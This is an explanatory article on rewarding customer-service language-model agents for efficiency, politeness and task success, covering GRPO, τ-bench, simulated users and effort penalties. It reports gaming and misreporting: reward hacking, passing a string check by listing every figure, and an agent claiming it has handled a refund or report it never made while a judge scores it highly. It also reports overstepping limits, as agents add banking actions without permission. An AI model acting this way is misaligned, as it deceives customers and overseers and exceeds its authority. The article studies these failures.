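# Rewarding conversational agents for smoothness, politeness and efficiency as well as task success

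## How a conversational agent is trained with rewards

A conversational agent is a computer program that carries out tasks for people by exchanging messages with them. It might rebook a flight, process a return or issue a refund. Most agents are now large language models, which write text in small pieces called tokens. Companies connect them to order records and payment systems so that they can act as well as talk. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning. The agent tries something, a program or a person gives the result a score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that whatever scored well becomes more likely.

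For agents that carry out tasks, the reward usually depends only on the outcome, so a refund that took twenty minutes earns the same reward as one that took a minute. Some researchers also try to reward efficiency, politeness and smoothness. Efficiency is how much the conversation achieves for the turns, words, time or user effort it takes. Politeness is wording and conduct that respect the other person's wish to be approved of and not imposed upon. Smoothness is how free the conversation is of misunderstandings, repetition, repairs and badly timed turns. Politeness and smoothness are harder to measure than the number of turns, so the reward depends a good deal on how researchers choose to measure them.

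### A conversation as a sequence of decisions

Researchers usually describe a conversation as a series of states and actions. Gao, Zhang and colleagues at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, train agents to handle complaints about food orders (*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, 2026). In their set-up, the state is the whole conversation so far, including the agent's initial instructions. An action has three parts: some reasoning that the user does not see, the reply itself, and a decision to continue the conversation or issue a voucher. The user's answer, which the agent cannot know in advance, then produces the next state.

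The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next reply or action in a given state. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible continuation and then samples one. Training changes these probabilities. Because the model samples its replies, the same complaint can get different replies.

Many agents can also call tools, which are commands that look something up or change a record. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of such agents, with one set of tasks in a shop and another at an airline. In the shop tasks, the customer cannot see the database, and the agent can reach it only through fifteen tools, seven of which can change something. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible,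 she wants whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. The agent may ask its questions in any order and look up any information. When the customer ends the conversation, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct final state (the bottle returned, nothing else changed) and whether the agent's messages contained the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The reward is 1 if both hold and 0 otherwise.

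One message by the user and the agent's reply to it make up a turn, however many tool calls come in between. The full record of a conversation, with its tool calls and rewards, is a trajectory. Because both the agent and the user vary from one attempt to the next, a single policy can produce a great many trajectories, and training tries to raise the average reward over all of them. This average is the expected total reward:

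J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards after successive actions, and E is the average over the conversations that the policy would produce. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent often gets a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end and nothing for the dozens of steps before it (Wang and Jiang, 2026, *SLEA-RL*). Without discounting, the expected total reward is then the share of conversations that succeed. Discounting makes a late success worth slightly less than an early one, which weakly rewards efficiency.

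### Simulated users, reward models and judges

An agent needs thousands of conversations to learn from, but real customers are expensive and will not repeat the same complaint eight times. Developers therefore train and test agents with a user simulator, a program that plays the user. Today the simulator is usually another language model, given instructions that the agent never sees. In τ-bench, for example, GPT-4 plays the customer from a written description of who she is and what she wants. Gao and colleagues also give each simulated customer a personality, with settings for how much they write, how readily they volunteer facts, how they behave in a dispute and how even-tempered they are.

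A language model trained as a helpful assistant is too helpful when it plays the customer. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested the same GPT-5.5-based agent with different users in τ-bench. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when leading commercial models played the user. With two smaller models that had no assistant training, its success rate was about 15 or 16 points below the human figure. With simulators trained specially for the role, it was within 10.3 points of that figure. Phan and colleagues also trained agents against their own simulator. These agents did better with nine unfamiliar simulated users than agents trained against GPT-5.5, which is encouraging but doesn't show that they would do better with real people.

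Besides a simulator to keep the conversation going, training needs a way to produce the reward. A program can check a database for a refund, but no database records whether the agent was courteous, so developers use one of two kinds of model to score that. A reward model is trained on human ratings or reactions to predict the score a reply would get. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes the standard method, in which people repeatedly choose the better of two replies and the reward model learns to give the preferred one the higher score. A model judge is a language model prompted to score replies against written criteria, and it needs no such training. Gao and colleagues use one to mark every reply against a list of principles covering the logic of the dialogue, empathy and company rules, with 0 for a violation, 0.5 for partial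 compliance and 1 for full compliance. The reward for each turn is a weighted sum of these marks.

According to Wang and colleagues, each source of reward has a weakness. A reward model reduces many people's varied opinions to one number. A judge passes on its own blind spots and stylistic biases. A database check is reliable but narrow.

### Learning from a group of conversations

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, combined these parts in a simple training loop. They first trained the model on about two thousand example conversations so that it could use tools, then applied reinforcement learning on 165 τ-bench tasks. For each task, the agent held eight separate conversations with a customer played by GPT-4o, each with working tools, a live database and a limit of 30 interaction turns. A conversation earned a reward of 1 if the agent completed the task correctly and 0 otherwise.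 The update changed only the probabilities of the agent's own words, since the agent had not written the customer's messages or the tools' output. Zhao and colleagues dropped τ-bench's second check, on what the agent had told the customer, because they found that it interfered with learning to use the tools.

The update itself follows a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training language models on mathematics. The agent holds several conversations for the same task, and each receives a reward. GRPO then gives conversation i the score

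Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

where rᵢ is its reward and the standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group are spread. If the score is positive, the conversation did better than the group's average and the update makes the agent's words in it more probable; if it is negative, the update makes them less probable. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to estimate how well things ought to be going at each point. GRPO uses the group's average for that purpose and saves the cost. Two brakes keep the changes small: a limit on how far the probabilities can move in one step, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

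If two of eight conversations succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one succeeds, its score rises to about +2.65. If four succeed, the scores are +1 and −1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives larger scores to tasks on which nearly every attempt succeeds or nearly every attempt fails. If all eight succeed, every score is zero and the agent learns nothing from that task, even if one conversation was pleasant and another exhausting.

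In the basic version, the score also applies equally to every word the agent wrote. A rude remark therefore becomes more likely if the conversation succeeded, and a gracious apology becomes less likely if it failed. Some variants score turns separately. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) explains that one of them, MT-GRPO, compares the reward at each turn with the rewards at the same turn in the rest of the group. Another known defect directly affects efficiency. According to *OR Else* (2026), the original method can favour longer and longer responses, and a later version, Dr. GRPO, corrects this bias.

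### Rewards for the task and rewards for the conversation

A task-success reward depends only on whether, or how fully, the agent completed the task. The simplest kind is a reward of 0 or 1, as in MUA-RL. An interaction reward is based on how the conversation went, regardless of whether the task succeeded.

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) is an early example of training with interaction rewards alone. It trained chatbots on a weighted sum of seven signals, including laughter, positive sentiment, the number of words the user wrote and the length of the conversation. The weights were nearly equal, between 0.12 and 0.16. Some of the signals were very crude. For example, a bot earned half a point for using a question word such as "how" or "why" and another half for a question mark. No signal measured politeness, yet the researchers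 noticed that the bots' language became more polite and cheerful after training. The reward also favoured longer conversations, which makes sense for a companion chatbot but makes very little sense for an agent that handles refunds.

Some newer systems separate task-success and interaction rewards less cleanly. Gao and colleagues use a simulated customer's satisfaction score as the end-of-conversation reward. The score reflects both whether the agent resolved the problem and how the customer feels by then, and nobody can tell from it how much each contributed.

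An agent games its reward when it raises the measured score but fails to improve, or even harms, what the score was meant to measure. Most researchers call this reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, under which a measured reward can be hacked if some change of policy would raise it while lowering the true reward.

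### Four conversations about a late delivery

This example and its scores are invented. A customer whose dinner arrived more than an hour late writes in to ask for a refund, which the company's rules entitle her to. The agent needs her order number and has a tool that issues refunds. A model judge rates the agent's politeness from 0 to 1.

| Conversation | Refund issued | Turns | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
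| A | yes | 4 | 0.2 |
| B | yes | 4 | 0.9 |
| C | yes | 12 | 0.9 |
| D | no | 3 | 1.0 |

In conversation A, the agent is correct but curt. It opens with "Order number." and, once it has the information it needs, writes "Late. Refunded." The customer gets her refund but may feel that she has been a nuisance.

Conversation B takes the same steps in the same number of turns. "I'm sorry your dinner came so late," the agent writes. "Could you send me the order number?" It later confirms that the refund is on its way to her card.

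Each sentence from the agent in conversation C is just as courteous, but the agent keeps asking for information it already has. By the eighth turn it is writing "Thank you so much for your patience! Could I take that order number once more?" and the customer answers "I've given it to you twice." The refund goes through in the twelfth turn. Agents in training get stuck repeating themselves in a similar way, although they may repeat database queries rather than questions to the customer. In one set of GRPO runs in *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), about 70% of conversations contained an exactly repeated tool call. Between 77% and 84% of those conversations reached the 16-turn limit, compared with 27% to 41% of conversations without a repeat.

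The agent is warmest in conversation D, but it never calls the refund tool, so the customer won't receive the refund. It writes, "Oh no, what a miserable end to a long day, I'm so sorry!" and then, "Please don't worry about a thing, I've taken care of it." The customer thanks it and leaves content after three turns.

One of Gao and colleagues' sample dialogues is surprisingly close to D. A simulated customer complains of a cold chocolate pudding, turns down a replacement and asks only that the restaurant be told. The agent promises to report the problem "directly to Bart immediately" (Bart is the restaurant). But the agent could only choose between chatting and issuing a voucher, and it chose to chat every time, so it sent no report within the simulation. The judge gave the dialogue 28 out of 28 for communication and 12 out of 12 for logic, while the simulated customer gave it 3 out of 5.

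## Task success as the only reward

An agent trained on task success alone learns whatever the test for success happens to cover. In τ-bench, the reward is the product of two checks:

r = r_action × r_output

The database check is strict, so an agent that returns the right water bottle but also changes the customer's address fails the task. The message check is a crude string search for values such as "54.04", which an agent could pass by listing every figure that might be right.

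Comparing databases only works if each task has a single right answer. A customer with no stated preference between two cards might pick either one, so the final database could differ between attempts. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote instructions for each customer, ran the task with a GPT-4 agent, removed any ambiguity they found and tried again. A program can calculate the resulting reward quickly, without relying on anyone's opinion of the conversation.

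Yao and colleagues also pointed out a gap in this reward. The shop's rules require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before a return, but an agent that issues the correct return without asking still earns a 1. The agent hardly needs the shop's rules to succeed. When Yao and colleagues deleted them from GPT-4o's instructions, its success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. At the airline, where the rules are more complicated and less intuitive, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

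### When the customer has to act too

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a third set of tasks, in which the agent gives technical support to a mobile phone customer. The agent can change the customer's account, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. The simulated customer therefore has 30 tools for operating a mock phone. At the end, small programs called assertions check the result, such as whether the phone now has service.

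Clear explanations count towards success here, because the agent often can't fix the phone without the customer's help. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 points lower when it had to guide a customer than when it controlled all the tools itself. For o4-mini, another OpenAI model, it was 25 points lower. Agents also tended to do better with a patient 41-year-old office administrator than with a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered and needs constant reassurance. But they did no better, and sometimes worse, with customers given no description than with the librarian, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from temperament.

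### Success on every attempt

An agent that handles a request correctly on Monday may get the same request wrong on Tuesday. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k (read "pass hat k") for this. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate conversations about the same task, averaged over tasks. If the agent holds n conversations about a task and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

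pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k conversations out of n. With six successes in eight conversations, pass^1 is 0.75, but pass^4 is only 15/70, or about 0.21. The more common measure pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, would be 1 for k = 4. That suits a programmer who can run several solutions and keep the one that works, but a customer usually gets one conversation.

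In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of shop conversations, but its pass^8 was below 25%. *τ-knowledge* (2026), from Sierra, the company that developed these tests, reports that leading models now routinely pass 80% of the shop, airline and phone tasks at the first attempt. Two models score 99.1% on the phone tasks in Artificial Analysis' independent ranking, *τ²-Bench Telecom*.

Sierra's newer banking tasks are much harder. The agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents and make 9.5 tool calls on average. GPT-5.5 led Sierra's own ranking with a pass^1 of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6%. Newer models score higher on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The two rankings may not use the same set-up, however.

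Some older scores are less exact than they look. A page in Princeton's ranking of agents, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory rules. Sierra has since corrected many of the older tasks, partly with fixes from Amazon and Anthropic.

### The argument for rewarding more than success

The argument for adding an interaction reward has three premises:

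1. Conversations with the same outcome get the same reward.
2. Users and the companies that run agents care about differences between those conversations.
3. Training therefore has no reason to prefer the better conversations, and may drift towards worse ones.

The argument for rewarding more than task success is strongest where agents already succeed nearly every time. On the phone tasks, success rates barely differ among the best models, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of conversations that all succeed. In banking, the best models still fail about half the tasks, and most customers would presumably prefer a correct answer to a more charming agent.

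### Same outcome, same reward

With a reward of 0 or 1 and no discounting, the first premise is true by definition, at least until the agent reaches a limit. τ-bench allows the agent 30 actions, counting both replies and tool calls. Unnecessary actions don't reduce the reward unless they keep the agent from finishing within that limit, in which case the reward is 0.

Basic GRPO also gives equal credit to everything the agent does within a conversation. To test the effect of finer credit, *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training agents from the same starting point, on the same airline and shop tasks and with the same simulated customer. One rewarded only task success. The other added a smaller credit for each stretch of work between two customer messages, based on the customer's next reaction. The reaction counted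 as +1 if the customer confirmed something or supplied requested information, and −1 if the customer asked for clarification or challenged a solution.

The extra credit raised the average success rate over nine sets of τ-bench tasks from 34.7% to 40.6% for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 42.5% to 52.7% for one with 14 billion. Each figure is an average over three training runs. Most of the gain came from phone support, which was not part of the reinforcement learning. On the original shop tasks, the smaller model did worse with the extra credit (43.8%) than without it (52.2%). In a single-run check on the smaller model, randomly assigning the plus and minus signs removed the gain over success-only training, so the content of the reactions seemed to matter.

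This result is useful even to a developer who cares only about success, because a success-only reward discards information that could help the agent succeed more often. But the τ-bench scores count only successes, so they don't measure whether the conversations also became more pleasant.

### Whether the differences matter to people

Some of the differences, such as extra turns, searches and tool calls, cost the company money. Sierra's announcement of τ³-Bench (2026), the edition that added banking and voice calls, reports that some models take nine times as long as others to reach similar accuracy. Sierra adds that the extra steps make an agent feel slower and less trustworthy to the user, which is plausible, but the announcement gives no survey of users. An agent that can issue vouchers, like the one Gao and colleagues trained, may also spend the company's money on compensation that the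 customer didn't need in order to succeed.

Some unwanted behaviour shows up in the database. Sierra found that many models carry out the right banking actions and then add supposedly helpful extras without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute alongside a request for a replacement card. An agent that does this fails the task. But an agent that wastes the customer's time with a sales pitch or asks the same question four times still passes, because neither changes the database.

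The second premise is therefore easy to accept in its general form, but it leaves open the much harder question of how much task success people would give up for a better conversation.

### Whether training drifts

The third premise combines a logical point, that training doesn't favor either of two conversations with the same reward, with a prediction that the agent will get worse. The prediction doesn't follow from the logical point. Most language models are already polite before this kind of training begins, and the penalty for moving away from the reference copy helps keep them that way. The agent is more likely to drift if a bad habit also helps it succeed. For example, asking for the order number again "just to be sure" might prevent an occasional mistake without reducing the agent's reward.

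Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, looked at what else changes when agents learn from final success. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on four kinds of task: writing code with feedback from tests, calling tools, querying databases and finding a way across a grid in a simple game. They then tested the models before and after training with different limits on the number of steps, and told the models what the limit was. A task counted as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded, which is much more forgiving than pass^k. These are the results for the larger model, trained with GRPO:

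| Task | A quarter of the steps: before → after training | All the steps: before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 42.8% → 31.5% | 56.8% → 66.5% |
| Tool calls | 4.8% → 3.8% | 37.8% → 45.0% |
| Database queries | 29.8% → 27.0% | 40.8% → 49.4% |
| Grid game | 34.0% → 31.9% | 58.5% → 78.0% |

On every task, training improved performance when the agent had plenty of steps and reduced it when the agent had few. Some tool-calling and grid tasks are impossible in so few steps, but Zhu and colleagues calculated how many were impossible and found that both models still had plenty of room to improve.

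To find out why, the researchers put the smaller model in the same situations before and after training and compared the quality of its next move. They did this only for code and the grid game, where they could score single moves reliably. Training had made the model better at recovering from mistakes, but not at avoiding them. The trained version made the better move in 46.8% of the coding situations and 42.8% of the game situations. When the researchers first introduced a mistake, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. While the model was learning to code, its reward for final success rose by 0.331, but the average score of its individual attempts fell by 0.097.

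A programmer may not mind if an agent writes three faulty versions before the right one, but in customer service, recovering from a mistake often means the customer has to sit through another question or apology. None of the study's tasks involved a user, so it supports the prediction about customer service only by analogy. The experiments with PPP, a training method that also rewards how the agent deals with its user, test the prediction more directly by comparing success-only training with fuller rewards.

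Zhu and colleagues also found a remedy that needs no interaction reward. Their method, BudgetMix, keeps the same reward for success but varies the step limit during training, from a tenth of the full allowance to the full allowance. When limited to a quarter of the steps, agents trained this way solved 7.5 percentage points more tasks on average than agents trained with the full allowance. When given all the steps, they did about as well or slightly better. BudgetMix also largely prevented the decline in the quality of individual moves.

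### Getting more out of the success check

BudgetMix points to an objection to the whole argument: perhaps developers don't need a second reward, only a more demanding test of success.

Even when task success is the only reward, an agent has some incentive to be courteous, because real customers can give up. Suppose that one customer in ten abandons a curt agent and nobody abandons a courteous one. Curtness then lowers the agent's expected reward by a tenth, and training will gradually discourage it. But the agent usually learns from a simulated customer, and if that customer never gives up, curtness has no effect on the reward. Developers could make the simulator less patient. Sierra's simulated callers, for example, have adjustable settings for patience and for how readily they interrupt. Even then, the reward would not reflect the annoyance of customers who stayed.

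Developers can also add rules of conduct to the check. Yao and colleagues suggest having a language model check whether the agent followed certain rules. In τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues let task writers describe conditions on the conversation in ordinary language, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue", although the phone tasks use only the assertions about the final state. An obvious rule for the shop is that the agent must get a clear yes before changing an order.

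Once a language model has to decide whether the agent followed a rule, the reward loses its main advantage, which is that a program can check it. Programs can be wrong too, as the 24 faulty airline tasks show, but people can correct a faulty answer key once for everyone, while a judge's mistakes may vary from one conversation to the next. When Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge single moves, even this strong model did not give consistently good guidance, particularly on the tool-calling tasks. Some interaction scores avoid this problem because a program can count turns or words, but it can't measure courtesy that way.

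The four conversations about the late delivery show how far a stricter check can go. The customer received her refund in A (curt), B (courteous and quick) and C (courteous but repetitive), but not in D (warm but useless). If the four form one GRPO group, they get these scores under three definitions of success:

| What counts as success | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refund | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
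| The refund within eight turns | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| The refund within eight turns, with an apology | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Under the ordinary definition of task success, the agent earns the same reward for writing "Late. Refunded." (A) or asking for the order number again and again (C) as it does for conversation B. If the conversation is limited to eight turns, or the customer loses patience at that point, C fails but A still scores the same as B. If success also requires an apology, only B succeeds. But then A, in which the customer got her money in four turns, scores the same as D, in which she got only a false promise. To rank A below B and above D, the developer needs a reward with more than two values. Adding a separate score for the conversation is one way to get it.

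## Efficiency: turns, words and the user's effort

The easiest score to add to task success is one that a program can compute. In the late-delivery example, the repetitive conversation C took twelve turns and the good conversation B took four, so even a small penalty for each turn would separate their scores. A program can also count the tokens that the user and the agent read and write, or time the conversation. But the user, or a model standing in for the user, has to judge how much effort the conversation took.

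### Where the measures disagree

Suppose a customer's phone has lost service. The support agent could ask for the 19-digit number printed on the SIM card. Or it could ask, in three separate turns, whether airplane mode is on, whether she has restarted the phone and whether she is travelling abroad. Asking for the SIM card number takes only one turn, but the customer has to find a pin, open the tray and read out tiny print. She can answer each of the other questions in a few seconds, so the three together take less effort and probably less time, despite using more turns.

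Designers of early voice systems faced a similar choice. *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent* (1997) compared an email system that led callers step by step with one that let them take the initiative. The second system didn't tell callers which words it could recognize, so they had to learn this themselves, and its more complex grammar could cause more speech recognition errors.

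Words and turns can also move in opposite directions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to ask about details missing from a request for a picture. They rewarded the model for the share of missing details it recovered, but not for brevity. This share rose from 27.7% to 78.2% when a patient simulated user answered a fixed number of questions. But across the tests with a fixed number of questions, the trained models' questions were about 22 to 37 words longer and the answers 7 to 10 words longer.

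They then tested the trained model with 76 real people, who could stop answering at any time. It produced closer matches to the target picture than the untrained model did, with fewer questions and in less total time. So the model became more efficient with people although nobody had rewarded it for efficiency. A penalty on tokens, like the one in CollabLLM (another method of training with simulated users), might have eliminated the longer questions.

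Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tried to measure the burden on the user more directly. Their cost for a conversation is a sum over the questions that the agent chooses to ask:

cost = Σ (1 + e + w)

A model judge rates each question from 0 to 1 on how hard it is to read (e) and how avoidable it is (w). A question is avoidable if, for example, the user has already answered it or the agent could look up the answer. Each question therefore counts as between 1 and 3 units.

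To check the formula, two professional annotators compared pairs of conversations. In 60 pairs with equal numbers of questions, they found the conversation with the higher effort score more tiring in 75% of the answers that weren't ties. Question length alone matched their judgments only 56.7% of the time, close to chance. Avoidable questions apparently bother people more than long ones, since avoidability alone matched the annotators' judgments 73.6% of the time and accounted for almost all of the formula's advantage.

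However, the annotators only read the conversations and didn't answer any questions. The formula also doesn't count the work of finding an answer. The question about the SIM card is clear and only the customer can answer it, so its penalty would be little more than 1, while the three easy questions would have a penalty of at least 3 in total.

### The price of a turn

For years, researchers trained dialogue systems with a much simpler reward, which gave 20 points for success and subtracted 1 point for every turn. This reward came with PyDial, an open-source toolkit for building systems that help people find things such as restaurants and laptops. In *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (2017), Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues used PyDial to create 18 standard training tasks, some with unhelpful users or frequent misunderstandings.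 *Cross-domain Dialogue Policy Transfer via Simultaneous Speech-act and Slot Alignment* (2018) describes a version in which the agent succeeds if the user finds a match, or learns that there isn't one, within 20 turns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for On-line Dialogue State Tracking* (2020) states the assumption behind the turn penalty, that a shorter dialogue is better.

If p is the agent's chance of success and n is the average number of turns, then without discounting

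expected reward = 20p − n

An extra question adds 1 to n, so if it raises the chance of success by Δp, it changes the expected reward by 20Δp − 1. The question is therefore worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. An agent with a 70% chance of finding the right restaurant should check the cuisine if that would raise its chance to 78% (increasing the expected reward by 0.6), but not if it would raise it only to 73% (reducing the expected reward by 0.4).

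The rule assumes that the question doesn't affect the length of the rest of the conversation. A question that saves two later turns is worth asking even if it has no effect on success. If three questions help only when the agent asks all of them, together they need to add more than 15 percentage points to the chance of success.

The break-even point also depends on numbers that researchers chose largely by convention. If success earns S points, failure loses F points and each turn costs c, a question pays when

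Δp > c / (S + F)

*Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) gives a reward of 30 points for success, −10 for failure and −1 per turn. An extra turn is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 1/40, or 2.5 percentage points, so an agent trained this way should ask some questions that the PyDial reward would discourage. Without the failure penalty, the threshold would rise to 3.3 points and the agent would skip more checks. *Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Learning from Failures* (2018) also notes that a lower failure penalty encourages riskier behaviour.

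Current models differ widely in how much each question improves their score, and only some would pass the 5-point test. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on tasks including τ²-bench's phone support, with simulated customers who gave details only when asked. On the phone tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and scored 5.5 points higher than when it couldn't ask any, or about 1 point per question. GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions and gained 31.9 points, or about 20 per question. Under the PyDial reward, the gain from Astra's questions would be about four times the penalty for the extra turns, while GPT-4.1's questions would lower its reward.

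The same reward gives the four late-delivery conversations 16 points for A (curt), 16 for B (courteous and quick), 8 for C (courteous but repetitive) and −3 for D (warm but useless). As a GRPO group, their advantages are +0.87, +0.87, −0.16 and −1.57. The repetitive conversation, C, now falls between B and D. A and B still tie because curtness takes no extra turns.

### Hard tasks and the user's patience

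A fixed penalty per turn can reward an agent for abandoning hard tasks. Suppose success earns 20 points, failure earns nothing and each turn loses one point. If the agent needs n more turns to have a chance p of success, it should continue only if 20p is greater than n. A simple request that needs 3 turns and has a 20% chance of success is worth 4 − 3 = +1 point, so the agent should try it. A complicated trip that needs 12 turns and has a 50% chance of success is worth 10 − 12 = −2 points, so the agent scores better by ending the conversation at once, even though most people planning a trip would surely accept twelve turns for an even chance of getting it booked.

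The per-turn penalty also makes scores hard to compare across tasks. A perfect 12-turn conversation about the trip scores 8 points, while a clumsy conversation that takes 6 turns to handle a 3-turn request scores 14. This matters less in GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task, but the agent still has an incentive to give up.

Li, Park and colleagues (2021), in *A Data-driven Approach to Estimate User Satisfaction in Multi-turn Dialogues*, proposed that users begin with a budget of patience that depends on the task. Each turn uses some of it, and the user leaves when the task is done or the budget runs out. In their simulations, they set the budget to the number of details in the user's goal plus the number of domains, such as hotels or trains. A user who wants a restaurant with a given area, cuisine and price starts with a budget of 3 + 1 = 4. A user planning a trip with five hotel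 details, four restaurant details and four train details starts with 13 + 3 = 16.

Real users don't say how much patience each turn uses up, so Li and colleagues trained two small neural networks to estimate, from past conversations, how much patience a user starts with and how much each turn uses. The estimates had to leave some patience before the last turn, since the user was still in the conversation. After the last turn, the remaining patience had to be zero or more if the task had succeeded and negative if it had failed.

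They tested this with two simulated users. The first cared only about finishing the task in few turns, and an agent trained for that user succeeded 87.9% of the time. The second disliked long lists of details and would ask or answer only one question at a time. This user had only 4 points and lost 1 per turn, plus 1 for every detail the agent mentioned or requested. Asking for the three restaurant details separately would therefore take 6 points. The original agent succeeded with the second user only 11.1% of the time, which rose to 40.5% after retraining on the estimated penalties.

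The method estimated quite accurately how much patience the second user lost, but Li and colleagues had programmed that user to follow a patience budget. Evidence from people is more limited. In conversations between paid crowd workers and competing dialogue systems, the estimated patience left at the end correlated at 0.92 with the workers' ratings of how appropriate the replies were. Yet some successful conversations ended with no patience left, perhaps because people who are paid to continue don't leave when they get fed up.

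A budget also has a limited effect on training. If every attempt at a task starts with the same budget, adding it to the reward raises every attempt's reward equally, so GRPO's scores stay the same. The budget then changes what the agent learns only through when the simulated user leaves. In a similar experiment, Pranav M R and colleagues gave some simulated users a random amount of patience, up to one question for each missing detail. Training with impatient users had no clear benefit. When tested against impatient users, the model trained with them recovered 65.9% of the details, while the model trained with patient users recovered 69.1%.

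It still makes sense to allow more questions for harder tasks. *IntentRL* (2026) trains an agent to clarify requests for long research reports. It got its best results with a limit of nine rounds of questions, far more than booking a late dinner should need.

### PPP: charging for effort

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) penalize an agent according to how much effort its questions demand from the user, regardless of the number of turns. Their method, PPP, has three goals: productivity (completing the task), proactivity (asking useful questions that don't burden the user) and personalization (asking them in the way the user prefers).

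Training begins with a vague request, which a language model makes by removing most of the details from a precise one. This cuts the average software request from 194 words to 11. In one research task, a long description of a child who went missing several times between 2014 and 2018 becomes a single question about the colour of "their" shirt in 2018. GPT-5-Nano plays the user and can still see the precise request. The agent can search code or documents, or ask the user a question.

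The simulated user then judges how much effort each question takes:

| Effort | What answering involves | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The answer is in the precise request | +0.05 for the whole conversation, if all questions are low-effort |
| Medium | The user thinks about it and has to say "I don't know" | −0.1 per question |
| High | The user has to do extra work, such as reading documentation or exploring code | −0.5 per question |

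Under PPP, the three easy questions about the phone earn a total of +0.05 if they are low-effort, while the question about the SIM card loses 0.5. A turn penalty reverses this order because it deducts 3 points for the easy questions and 1 for the hard one. PPP does not penalize an agent for asking many low-effort questions.

Each simulated user also has a preference about questions, such as short questions of one sentence, multiple choice or no questions at all. The agent gets another 0.05 if it follows the preference fully and loses points if it doesn't. For example, it loses 0.1 for each question that is too long for a user who prefers short ones, and 0.5 for each open question to a user who prefers multiple choice. Sun and colleagues trained on twelve preferences and kept eight others for testing, including questions in Italian and questions that contain a joke.

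The total reward is the sum of the three parts:

R = R_productivity + R_proactivity + R_personalization

Before calculating the GRPO scores, Sun and colleagues clip this total, so that anything above 1 becomes 1 and anything below 0 becomes 0. This has some odd effects. In the following examples, the agent always follows the user's preference and gets the 0.05 for it:

| Task result | Questions | Total | After clipping |
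|---|---|---|---|
| Fully successful | All low-effort | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Fully successful | One medium-effort | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Fully successful | Two high-effort | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Half successful | All low-effort | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Failed | All low-effort | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Failed | One high-effort | −0.45 | 0.00 |

A fully successful conversation already earns 1 from the task, so the two bonuses can only offset penalties, and perfect questions score no higher than questions that neither gain nor lose points. A failed conversation scores the same with one high-effort question as with ten. The penalties are severe enough that succeeding after two high-effort questions earns less than failing politely after a few easy ones.

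### What each part of the reward does

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, a model with 36 billion parameters, on two kinds of task. In the software task, the agent has to find the functions in a program that need changing. The success score for this task, F1, combines the share of the right functions that the agent finds and the share of its answers that are right. In the research task, BrowseComp-Plus, the agent answers difficult questions, and each answer is either right or wrong. The researchers then removed parts of the reward to see what would change. All scores are out of 100, and "success" here means PPP's productivity score.

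| Training | Software: success | Software: proactivity | Software: personalization | Research: success | Research: proactivity | Research: personalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.59 | 43.70 | 69.07 | 18.20 | 37.60 | 64.76 |
| Success only | 56.77 | 42.45 | 57.43 | 25.45 | 39.60 | 48.21 |
| No proactivity reward | 53.35 | 37.75 | 94.21 | 23.00 | 44.79 | 77.18 |
| No personalization reward | 55.48 | 87.15 | 47.25 | 26.60 | 47.42 | 55.48 |
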